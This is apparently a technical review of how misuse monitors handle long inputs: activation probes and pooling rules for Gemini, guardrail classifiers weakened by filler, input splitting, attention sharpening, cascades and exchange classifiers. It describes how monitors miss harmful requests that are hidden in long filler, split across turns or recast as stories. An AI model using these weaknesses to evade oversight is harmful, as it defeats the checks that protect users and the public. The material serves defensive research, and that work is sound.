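Almost all of this evidence comes from short prompts. Zhang and colleagues added a single word, and Uppaal and colleagues used single messages with no padding. Ferrao and colleagues and Yeo and colleagues mostly studied requests hidden behind a cover story. A cover story changes how the request reads, while the canal history only surrounds it, so a model could learn to recognize a disguised request and still miss one surrounded by harmless text. SAID comes closest to testing long inputs because it splits anything over 500 tokens, but its tests used jailbreaks rather than harmless filler.

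Earlier results give conflicting hints about whether long filler would make a model misstate a request's intent. In Du and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B solved fewer problems when they were padded but could still recite them, so a model might also be able to restate a padded request that it would misjudge. But in LongGuard, GuardReasoner-8B's recall fell sharply even though it wrote out its reasoning.

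To test directly where the failure occurs, researchers could pad the AIMS prompts with encyclopedia text and score the stated intents separately from the labels. Wrong intents would suggest that the model misread the prompt, while accurate intents with wrong labels would suggest that it failed after identifying the intent.

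## How the Gemini misuse probes combine evidence across a long prompt

A developer can also check for harmful intent by reading a model's internal states, without asking the model to write anything. Google DeepMind does this with activation probes to detect people asking Gemini for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. Some probes missed almost every attack in the long prompts, while others missed almost none. The main difference was the pooling rule, which turns many per-token scores into one.

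### How the probes work

A probe starts from the internal state that Gemini 2.5 Flash computes for each token at a layer halfway through the network. In most of the probes, a small neural network reduces each state to 100 numbers, and a weighted sum of those numbers gives the token a harm score. A pooling rule combines the tokens' scores, and the system flags the prompt if the result is above a threshold. Gemini already computes the internal states to answer the prompt, so running a probe takes less than a ten-thousandth of the computation needed to have a language model classify it.

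The researchers trained the probes on 3,175 examples, none of them long. Training adjusts a probe's weights to raise the pooled score of attacks and lower that of harmless prompts. The result depends partly on the random starting values, so the team trained each kind of probe 100 times and kept the version with the lowest error on a separate set of short prompts, which they also used to choose the threshold.

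Each harmful long prompt in the tests contained a request for help with a cyberattack among code repositories on related subjects. The request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The harmless long prompts had a similar structure but used ordinary coding requests. They averaged more than 900,000 tokens, so a 50-token request would make up less than 0.01% of a prompt of that length.

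### Four pooling rules

In the formulas below, *v*<sub>j</sub> is the harm score of token *j* and *n* is the number of tokens. Mean pooling gives every token the same weight:

mean = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>j</sub> *v*<sub>j</sub>

Attention-weighted pooling weights the tokens as an attention head does, using an importance score, *s*<sub>j</sub>, that the probe gives each token:

attention = Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*s*<sub>j</sub>) *v*<sub>j</sub> / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*s*<sub>j</sub>)

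Maximum pooling keeps only the highest harm score:

maximum = max<sub>j</sub> *v*<sub>j</sub>

Rolling-window pooling calculates an attention-weighted average for every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest of these averages. For the window that ends at token *t*, with both sums running from *j* = *t* − 9 to *t*:

window(*t*) = Σ exp(*s*<sub>j</sub>) *v*<sub>j</sub> / Σ exp(*s*<sub>j</sub>)

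rolling = max<sub>t</sub> window(*t*)

Except for the mean probe, the real probes each apply their rule several times in parallel, with different learned weights each time, and combine the results.

An invented example shows how the rules behave as an input grows. Twenty neighbouring tokens belong to a harmful request and score +12, every other token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. The mean is then

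(20 × 12 − (*n* − 20)) / *n* = 260/*n* − 1

For attention-weighted pooling, suppose the harmful tokens' importance scores are 5 higher than those of the other tokens.

| Tokens in the input | Mean | Attention-weighted | Maximum | Rolling window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | +0.30 | +11.3 | +12 | +12 |
| 20,000 | −0.99 | +0.7 | +12 | +12 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | −0.96 | +12 | +12 |

With mean pooling, the probe's score drops below the threshold once the input is longer than 260 tokens. Attention-weighted pooling works up to about 36,000 tokens, then fails because of the same dilution that affects attention heads. To reach the threshold at a million tokens, it would need a gap of 8.3 instead of 5 between the attention scores of harmful and distractor tokens.

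The maximum stays at +12 however much harmless text surrounds the request, but every harmless token is also a chance for a false alarm. Suppose one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the threshold by accident, independently of the others. The probability that a harmless input of *n* tokens contains at least one such token is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)<sup>*n*</sup>

A maximum rule would flag 0.2% of harmless inputs at 200 tokens, 18% at 20,000 and nearly all of them at a million. It would flag only 1% at a million tokens if the false-positive rate were about one token in 100 million.

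A rolling window gives some protection against false alarms from a single stray token, because a false alarm then usually takes two errors, a high harm score and a high importance score. Suppose one harmless token scores +5 for harm and the nine others in its window score −1. The maximum is +5, but the plain average of the window is −0.4. If the token's importance score is also 5 higher than its neighbours', it gets 94% of the weight and the window's weighted average rises to +4.7.

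The trade-off also appears outside misuse detection. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which looks for environmental, social and governance topics in text, notes that maximum pooling strengthens signals that occur in only a few tokens but is more sensitive to outliers. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports a test on detecting false statements in answers of about 740 tokens, in which maximum pooling did better than mean pooling on one model's answers and equally well on another's.

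### Missed attacks and false alarms at a million tokens

The Gemini results follow the same pattern as the invented example. The last row shows an attention-weighted probe trained on both short and long prompts.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
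| Rolling window (the selected probe) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Maximum, in testing only | 8.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
| Maximum, in training and testing | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| Attention-weighted, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

The miss rates of the probes trained on short prompts are all consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks. If the set was that size, the mean probe missed 229 attacks, the attention-weighted probe 203 and the selected probe 7, so small differences between the better probes are weak evidence that one is better than another.

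The researchers set the thresholds on short prompts, so some of the misses could come from a threshold that is wrong for long ones. Sensitivity (*d*′) helps to check this. For the mean probe, it falls from about 3.4 on short prompts to 0.2 on long ones, so no threshold would separate long attacks from long harmless prompts. For the attention-weighted probe, it falls from about 4.0 to 2.1, if the absence of false alarms counts as half an error. Lowering that probe's threshold until it flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, as the selected probe does, would raise its recall from 12% to very roughly 40%. The selected probe's recall is 97%, and its sensitivity is no lower on long prompts than on short ones.

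The selected probe's success shows that the model's internal states near the request still contain evidence of harm, even when most of a million tokens surround it. When the mean and attention-weighted probes miss an attack, they most likely give that evidence too little weight, since they start from the same internal states.

In Kramár and colleagues' tests, the attention-weighted probe missed 88% of the long attacks and raised no false alarms on 812 long harmless prompts. In a second set of results, with a different threshold, it missed 92% of the attacks and again raised no false alarms. These results contradict their statement that the probe suffers from "overtriggering on long contexts", meaning that it raises too many false alarms. The results are consistent with their explanation elsewhere in the paper that the maximum rule prevents "dilution of the signal".

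How often the maximum rule raises false alarms depends heavily on how the probe was trained. The probe that flagged 44% of long harmless prompts was trained with attention-weighted pooling, and the researchers switched to the maximum only for the test. During such training, a stray high score in a harmless prompt adds little to the training loss if the token has a low weight, so training does little to correct it. Training with the maximum directly penalises the token that would cause the false alarm, and it lowered the rate to 7.8%. But a larger probe trained the same way flagged 82%, so training with the maximum doesn't reliably prevent false alarms.

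Stray scores in real text are also less independent than in the invented example. The probe that flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts flagged 1.9% of the short ones. If its errors were independent and the short prompts were 10,000 tokens long, it would have flagged about 82% of harmless 900,000-token prompts, and even more if the short prompts were shorter than that. One possible reason the actual rate is lower is that code repeats itself, so a probe that scores one passage correctly probably scores similar passages correctly too.

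### Training on long prompts

Attention-weighted pooling can handle a million tokens if the training data include inputs that long. The probe in the last row of the table missed only 1.3% of long attacks. Long training prompts may help because they require the probe to learn a large gap between the importance scores of harmful and harmless tokens, which short prompts never require.

Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The internal states for all the long prompts didn't fit in the memory of the chips used to train the probe, so the system had to keep moving data in and out. The selected probe has a similar error rate on long prompts without having been trained on them.

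The team also used AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from an attention-weighted probe, it produced and tested about 2,500 designs. The best design uses each feature's highest and lowest values across the prompt, a form of maximum pooling that the search found by itself. This probe missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long harmless prompts. Because the search used some long prompts to choose between designs, this result is weaker evidence that training on short prompts is enough.

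Better ways of pooling the token scores do not help much when the request is disguised. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story. The harmful wording in these attacks may be weak throughout, and no pooling rule can recover a signal that is missing from all the token scores.

### Gemini 2.5 Flash, Pro and Flash Lite as classifiers

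Kramár and colleagues also asked three Gemini models to decide whether each prompt requested help with a cyberattack. The table includes harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as how a well-known data breach happened.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 14.1% |
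| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% | 25.5% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |

Flash and Pro missed no more of the long attacks than of the short ones, although the long prompts were many times longer than any in Chen and colleagues' tests. It may have helped that Flash and Pro are general models built for very long inputs. The placement of the requests may also have helped, since two of the three positions were the start and end of the prompt, where Chen and colleagues' classifiers did best.

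Flash Lite, the smallest of the three, missed more than half of the long attacks. Its sensitivity fell from about 3.7 to 2.7, and its threshold for flagging anything rose. It accepts up to a million tokens, as the other two do, so a large input limit doesn't guarantee that a model will use long inputs well.

Pro missed more attacks than Flash at both lengths, even though it is the more capable model, but it also flagged fewer than half as many harmless security questions. Sensitivity, calculated from the short attacks and those questions, is about 2.4 for Flash and 2.5 for Pro. The two models therefore distinguish attacks from legitimate questions about equally well, but Pro requires stronger evidence before flagging a prompt. Changing the instructions had a similar effect. Across eight alternative versions, any reduction in misses came with more false alarms, and vice versa.

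Which classifier is best depends on how much each kind of error matters. The paper's main measure counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and a company doesn't want to block ordinary users. By this measure, Flash has an error of 2.04%, Pro 2.21% and the selected probe 2.64%. If a false alarm counts fifty times as much as a missed attack, the selected probe has the lowest error, at 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash.

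This kind of overall score can hide a serious weakness. With the fifty-to-one weights, the attention-weighted probe scores 0.94%, the same as Pro, even though it misses 92% of long attacks.

### Sending uncertain prompts to a larger model

A developer can combine a probe with a language model that needs more compute. In this arrangement, called a cascade, the probe scores every prompt. The system treats prompts that score below a lower threshold as harmless and those that score above an upper threshold as attacks. The language model makes the final decision on prompts that score between the two.

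To set the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with a system that sends every prompt to the language model. They then gradually use the probe alone for prompts at both ends of its scale, labelling the lowest-scoring ones harmless and the highest-scoring ones attacks. At each step, they choose the change that adds the least error per call saved. Some changes reduce the error because the probe correctly classifies some prompts that the language model gets wrong, so the best cascade makes fewer errors than the language model alone.

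The lowest error came from sending a small share of prompts to Flash, given as 8% in the main text and about 3% in an appendix. If all prompts were equally long, a cascade that sent 8% of them to Flash would cost about 8% as much as running Flash on everything, since the probe costs almost nothing. The paper also reports that a cascade can have a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Most of the confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers drew the cost curves from the test data, so the advantage in accuracy is less certain than the saving.

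A cascade can correct the probe only when the probe's score is uncertain, so the pooling rule matters just as much with a cascade. In the invented example, mean pooling gives a 20,000-token attack a score of −0.99, while a completely harmless prompt scores −1.00. A band of uncertain scores wide enough to include the attack would also include nearly all harmless long prompts. With a rolling window, the attack scores +12, and the system can flag it without running the language model.

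In earlier work at Anthropic, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that probes work well as a first stage. Their linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use cascades that start with a probe.

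Another way to save computation is to let the model that held the conversation assess it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, add a short instruction after each of Claude's replies asking for a brief safety assessment. The system has already stored the computations for the conversation, so it only has to process the instruction and generate a few words. At a false positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they would not reveal harm that both missed.

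### When the whole conversation matters

Maximum and rolling-window pooling suit a harmful request that occupies one short passage, but they are less suitable when the verdict depends on the whole conversation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations that could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. This category is broader than harmful intent, because most people who ask for medical advice mean no harm.

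Attention-weighted pooling, the mean, and an average weighted by the harm scores did best on the six test datasets. Maximum pooling and a rolling average over 40 tokens generally did worse, although they did almost as well on a set of medical records. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes of a conversation usually depend on context from every token, but that specific words may be enough to identify them in the medical records.

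A window of ten tokens can capture information from much earlier in the prompt, because each token's internal state already reflects the text before it. In the earlier example of fraud against parents, the request for the letter might come many pages after the user mentions owning the bank account. If Gemini connects the two, the internal states near the request could reflect the fraud, and a small window would be enough to detect it. Otherwise, each passage may look harmless, and the window is too short to include both.

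McKenzie and colleagues also tested a cascade, which sends the prompts closest to the median probe score to a language model and then averages the two scores. The cascade did better than either method alone, even when the language model was worse than the probe, so the two must make different errors. But half of the conversations in each test set were high-stakes, so the median was a reasonable place to look for uncertain cases. Nearly all real requests are harmless, so their median prompt would be plainly harmless. The Gemini cascade avoids this problem by using separate thresholds.

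### A running memory

A probe can also combine evidence by updating a memory after each token. The simplest version is a moving average, which Cunningham and colleagues used to help probes with long inputs. Kramár and colleagues tested a version in which the new average is half the current token's score plus half the previous average, and the prompt's score is the highest average reached. A single stray token can still raise that score sharply, since one score of +12 after a long run of −1 raises the average to +5.5. The probe missed only 1.7% of long attacks, but it flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about security.

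Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, let the probe learn how much to change its memory. Their probe, ICP, reads the internal states of Beam, a language model from the company Reflection AI, and uses a small recurrent network called a minGRU. In simplified form, its memory after token *t* is

*m*<sub>t</sub> = (1 − *g*<sub>t</sub>) *m*<sub>t−1</sub> + *g*<sub>t</sub> *c*<sub>t</sub>

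Here *c*<sub>t</sub> is new information from the token, and *g*<sub>t</sub> is a number between 0 and 1, calculated from the same token, that sets how much of the old memory to replace. The memory lasts through long filler only if *g*<sub>t</sub> is extremely close to 0 for harmless text. To keep half of a signal across 20,000 tokens of filler, *g*<sub>t</sub> would have to average about 0.000035. The probe can avoid this problem when a single passage is clearly harmful, because it scores every token and can flag the passage immediately.

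The researchers divided conversations into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and had a language model label the chunks. They trained ICP on about a million labelled chunks and tested it on 6,282 new conversations in which Beam or another model worked with tools. The table shows the results with thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a separate set.

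| Monitor | Harmful chunks caught | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful conversations caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICP, running memory | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
| Probe that scores each token separately | 83.3% | 8.7% | 92.7% | 5.3% |
| Attention-weighted probe | 88.4% | 16.7% | 93.0% | 6.0% |
| Kimi K3, a language model | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 5.9% |

The running memory mainly helped monitors locate where the harm was, and made little difference to whether they caught a harmful conversation. The probe that takes an attention-weighted average over everything so far keeps some weight on a harmful request after the conversation has moved on, which may be why it flagged so many harmless chunks.

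When Alfano and colleagues trained the same kind of probe with one label per conversation instead of labelling each chunk, it became slightly better at recognising harmful conversations but much worse at locating the harmful parts. A system that only sends conversations for review could use conversation labels, which take less work to produce, but one that interrupts the model in the middle of a task has to locate the harm.

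On 3,217 harmless programming sessions of up to about a million tokens, ICP flagged 0.56% and the attention-weighted probe 1.62%. In harmful conversations, detection declined for all the monitors as more text came before a chunk, though ICP detected harm best throughout. This evidence is weaker because only 29 of the conversations compared had more than 128,000 tokens before a chunk. The content also varied with length, so length itself may not have caused the decline.

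These tests do not show whether a running memory is better than the rolling window in the Gemini probe. Alfano and colleagues did not include the rolling window in their comparison, and they did not place the same request in different amounts of filler. A direct test would train both designs on the same internal states and run them on the same million-token prompts. It would have to use one model, because a probe normally works only with the model it was trained on. Bakker and Louizos (2026), however, had some success transferring probes between models in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*.

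## Checking long inputs in pieces and sharpening attention

A developer who can't retrain a safety classifier can still split its long inputs or sharpen its attention. Splitting cuts a long input into pieces, and the classifier judges each piece separately. Sharpening leaves the input whole but makes a few attention heads concentrate more on the tokens they already weight most heavily. Chen and colleagues tested both methods on six of the classifiers from their main test.

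### Splitting the input

The system runs the classifier on consecutive pieces of 64, 128, 256 or 512 words and flags the whole input if the classifier labels any piece unsafe. This is maximum pooling over pieces instead of tokens. In the canal example, the fraudulent request makes up 1.3% of the input, but 31% of a 128-word piece that contains all of it.

Splitting long inputs doesn't require access to the classifier's internals, and some small classifiers already depend on it. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* accepts at most 512 tokens, so Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel.

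### Sharpening attention

An attention head's temperature, τ, controls how strongly it favours high-scoring tokens:

*w*<sub>j</sub> = exp(*s*<sub>j</sub>/τ) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(*s*<sub>k</sub>/τ)

The earlier formula for attention weights has τ = 1. In the earlier illustration, each of 50 harmful tokens scored 3 higher than the filler. Halving the temperature to τ = 0.5 doubles this gap to 6, which raises the harmful passage's share of attention among 32,000 filler tokens from 3% to 39%.

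| Temperature | Effective gap | Share with 1,000 filler tokens | 32,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 95% | 39% | 2% |
| 0.3 | 10 | over 99% | 97% | 52% |

Halving the temperature only delays dilution. The passage keeps half of the attention up to about 20,000 filler tokens instead of 1,000, but its share still falls below half on longer inputs because the score gap it needs keeps growing with input length. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) shows this with the card game SET, using an attention layer with hand-set weights. With its temperature tuned for 8 cards on the table, the layer made mistakes from 48 cards upwards. When the temperature was lowered as the number of cards grew, the layer was right on every deal up to 364 cards.

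Other methods therefore adjust the temperature to the input. *TabICLv2* (2026) describes one that multiplies attention scores by the logarithm of the input's length and by a number the model learns for each head. Veličković and colleagues set the temperature according to how widely a head spreads its attention.

Chen and colleagues used fixed temperatures between 0.1 and 0.7, and sharpened only the 1%, 5% or 10% of heads that most consistently favoured harmful passages over filler. The choice of heads matters because a lower temperature can't help a head that scores the filler higher. Setting the temperature too low reduces the gain on long inputs and can lower the score on short ones. At 32,768 words, with 10% of the heads sharpened, the average F1 score rose from 40.2 without sharpening to 56.2 at a temperature of 0.5, but only to 48.6 at 0.1. At 256 words, sharpening the same heads at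 0.1 lowered the score from 82.7 to 79.0.

### Routing by length

The best setting depends on the input's length. For 256-word inputs, the six classifiers did better on average without splitting than with any piece size. Pieces of 128 words gave the best average for inputs of 1,024 to 16,384 words, and pieces of 256 words were best for inputs of 32,768 words.

Chen and colleagues therefore made a routing table for each classifier, listing the setting with the highest F1 score at each of eight lengths, separately for requests and replies. One option was to change nothing. They chose the settings using 70% of the passages in their main test and kept the other 30% for evaluation.

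In use, the classifier first reads the whole input. An "unsafe" verdict is final, so the remedy can't miss a harmful input that the classifier already catches. If the verdict is "safe", the system applies the setting listed for the input's length.

Routing adds little to the gain from splitting. Splitting with one fixed setting raised the classifiers' average score across five tests from 61.8 to 82.2, and the full routing procedure raised it to 83.6.

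### Gains and costs

The five tests were the main padded test, two sets of long jailbreak prompts and two sets of padded chatbot replies. On average, routed splitting raised scores by 21.8 points and routed sharpening by 12.6. Splitting also made performance depend much less on length. In the main test, F1 fell from 82.7 at 256 words to 40.2 at 32,768 without a remedy, but only from 85.0 to 79.4 with splitting. Both remedies also helped when the filler was computer code, Chinese text or chatbot conversations.

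| Classifier | Gain from splitting | Gain from sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| NemotronGuardV3-8B | 40.0 | 26.8 |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 40.0 | 28.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 26.4 | 11.5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 22.7 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| PolyGuard-7B | −0.1 | 1.3 |

Splitting text into pieces raised PolyGuard's score by 2 points in the main test but lowered it on both sets of replies. PolyGuard had less to gain because its scores were already high. It also wrongly flags about a third of short harmless passages, so each extra piece adds another chance of a false alarm.

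Some of the largest gains come from repairing broken outputs. On one set of jailbreak prompts, splitting the input into pieces raised YuFeng-XGuard's recall from 11% to 100%, but 88% of its outputs before splitting had been unreadable.

Routed splitting processes 1.44 times as many tokens as a single check at 256 words and 2.94 times as many at 32,768. Sharpening processes between 1.48 and 1.76 times as many, since it needs at most one extra reading of the input, but it requires access to the classifier's attention heads, so it can't be used with closed models.

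### How false alarms add up

As with maximum pooling over tokens, the risk of a false alarm grows with the number of pieces. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a harmless document of 64 pieces is

1 − 0.99<sup>64</sup> = 47%

The table shows Chen and colleagues' results at 32,768 words with a single piece size for all six classifiers. The recall figures for splitting are estimates derived from the F1 scores and false positive rates.

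| Piece size | Pieces | F1 | Recall | False positive rate | Recall minus false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 1 | 40.2 | 29% | 16% | 13 points |
| 512 words | 64 | 77.5 | about 79% | 35% | 44 points |
| 256 words | 128 | 78.1 | about 85% | 45% | 40 points |
| 128 words | 256 | 77.4 | about 90% | 58% | 32 points |
| 64 words | 512 | 76.1 | about 95% | 75% | 20 points |

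Checking inputs in 512-word pieces brings recall back to 79%, the same as on 256-word inputs. The classifiers still don't separate harmful from harmless inputs as well as they did on 256-word inputs, where the difference in the last column was 64 points.

F1 varies by only 2 points across the four piece sizes, while the false positive rate more than doubles. F1 changes so little because 58% of the test inputs are harmful. A classifier that flagged every input would have an F1 of 73.3, so the improvement from 40.2 to almost 80 is less impressive than it looks.

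False alarms matter more when harmful inputs are rare. Across all lengths, routed splitting raised the false positive rate from 16.9% to 29.4%, and sharpening raised it to 21.9%. If 100 of 10,000 inputs were harmful, splitting would add about 1,240 false alarms and catch at most 100 more harmful inputs. Ordinary documents might cause fewer false alarms, because some of the harmless passages in these tests came from benchmarks designed to look alarming.

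With 512-word pieces, the false positive rate rose from 14.2% for one piece to 22.2% for eight. If errors were independent, continuing at that pace would have brought the rate to about 64% for 64 pieces, but the measured rate was 35%. One reason is that errors cluster. An article about a famous poisoner might trigger false alarms in several pieces, but the document counts as one false alarm. Differences between the classifiers also slow the rise in the average rate, because a classifier that flags readily soon flags most documents and has few left to add.

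A developer could make the classifier require stronger evidence before flagging each piece. To keep the false positive rate for a 64-piece document at 1%, the rate for each piece would have to be about 0.016% if errors were independent. The developer could instead require two flagged pieces, which would reduce the false positive rate in the example from 47% to about 14%. But the system would then miss a harmful request that sits entirely in one piece.

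*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) tests a compromise, averaging the two highest scores, on a guardrail that compares a model's internal states with those for 50 acceptable and 50 unacceptable examples. On prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, AUROC, the probability that a harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one, was 0.722 when the guardrail read only the final state. When it read a state every 256 tokens, AUROC was 0.815 using the highest score and 0.828 using the average of the top two.

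### Harm that no single piece contains

A boundary between pieces can cut a request in two. A 40-word request placed at random in a long document has about a 30% chance of crossing a boundary with 128-word pieces and an 8% chance with 512-word pieces. Chen and colleagues' pieces did not overlap. Ronchetti made neighbouring 256-token windows share 64 tokens, so that any statement of up to 64 tokens would appear whole in at least one window. This overlap adds about a third more windows, which requires more computation and creates more opportunities for false alarms.

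Overlapping the pieces doesn't help when the relevant parts are far apart. If the request for the letter to parents and the remark about the bank account are on different pages, even a checker that judges each piece perfectly would miss the fraud.

Ronchetti found a similar problem in a test of whether an answer agreed with a long source passage. The answer came last, so internal states from earlier in the text could not reflect any conflict with it. Reading a state every 256 tokens lowered AUROC from 0.607 to 0.562, although the same method had helped detect harmful content.

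Splitting can also remove context that shows a passage is harmless. A threat quoted in a court report looks worse without the sentence that identifies it as evidence. This may be one reason shorter pieces caused more false alarms even when the number of pieces was the same. With 64 pieces, the false positive rate was 44% for 64-word pieces and 35% for 512-word pieces.

Unrelated text can also prevent false alarms by making the whole input look safer. When She and colleagues added five harmless Wikipedia extracts to harmless questions, about 14% of the guardrails' verdicts changed, mostly from wrong to right. Removing the surrounding text would bring some of those false alarms back.

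### Judging a reply together with its conversation

Anthropic encountered the problem of separated evidence in its own safeguards. Its earlier system used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply. Both could miss harm if the user split a harmful request into many harmless-looking parts, or if the reply made sense only alongside the prompt.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the reply in the context of the conversation as the model writes it. The reply can reveal an aim that was hard to see in the prompt, because the model often has to combine the scattered parts of the request to answer it.

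The researchers paid people to look for ways past each version of the system. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Computing cost relative to separate checks | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
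| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Activation probe first, exchange classifier if needed | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier's lower vulnerability rate is based on only two discoveries in 226,000 attempts. At the old rate, testers would have found about four, so chance could explain the difference. The researchers also changed the rewards and half of the questions before testing the last two systems, so comparisons with the first two are less certain.

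The final system saves computation by using a cascade, in which the probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the scores from both. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that this adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

An exchange classifier addresses a different problem from splitting. It can connect evidence in different parts of a conversation, but it has to read all the harmless text in between. Cunningham and colleagues did not measure how its accuracy changes as that text grows.

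### Adding a second, whole-input check

A system can check each piece for concentrated harm and the whole input for harm that emerges from several parts together. Chen and colleagues' routing already includes a whole-input check, but it uses the same classifier that dilution weakens.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested whether access to the earlier conversation helps a monitor detect misuse. They simulated 1,165 conversations with an AI agent, and in half of them the user split a harmful task into requests that looked innocent separately. With thresholds that flagged at most 10% of harmless conversations, a monitor given only the agent's current message caught 78% of the harmful ones, while a monitor that judged the same messages with the earlier conversation as context caught 94%.

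The second monitor, which had the wider view, was less successful at locating the harm. Its first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task in at most 43% of harmful conversations. Most of the other first flags came too early, often during preparations that were not harmful in themselves.

Length is still a problem when a model checks the whole input at once, even if the model is more capable. *Classifier Context Rot* (2026) found this when GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro monitored long records of AI coding work. The researchers inserted a malicious action into a harmless record, or surrounded a record of harmful behaviour with harmless ones.

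Summaries can bring distant evidence together without making one model read all the filler. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic reduces each interaction to a few hundred tokens and then has a model assess many summaries together. In the paper's example, a single request for Claude to click a button on a website could be a routine test, but the pattern across many such requests could reveal a scheme to defraud advertisers.

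The same approach could work for pieces of a long document if the summaries kept the important details. In Anthropic's checks, human raters judged 98% of the summaries complete enough to assess harm, but each of those summaries covered a whole interaction. Summarising a document in pieces is harder because the model has to keep a detail, such as who owns the bank account, when the text that makes it important is in another piece.
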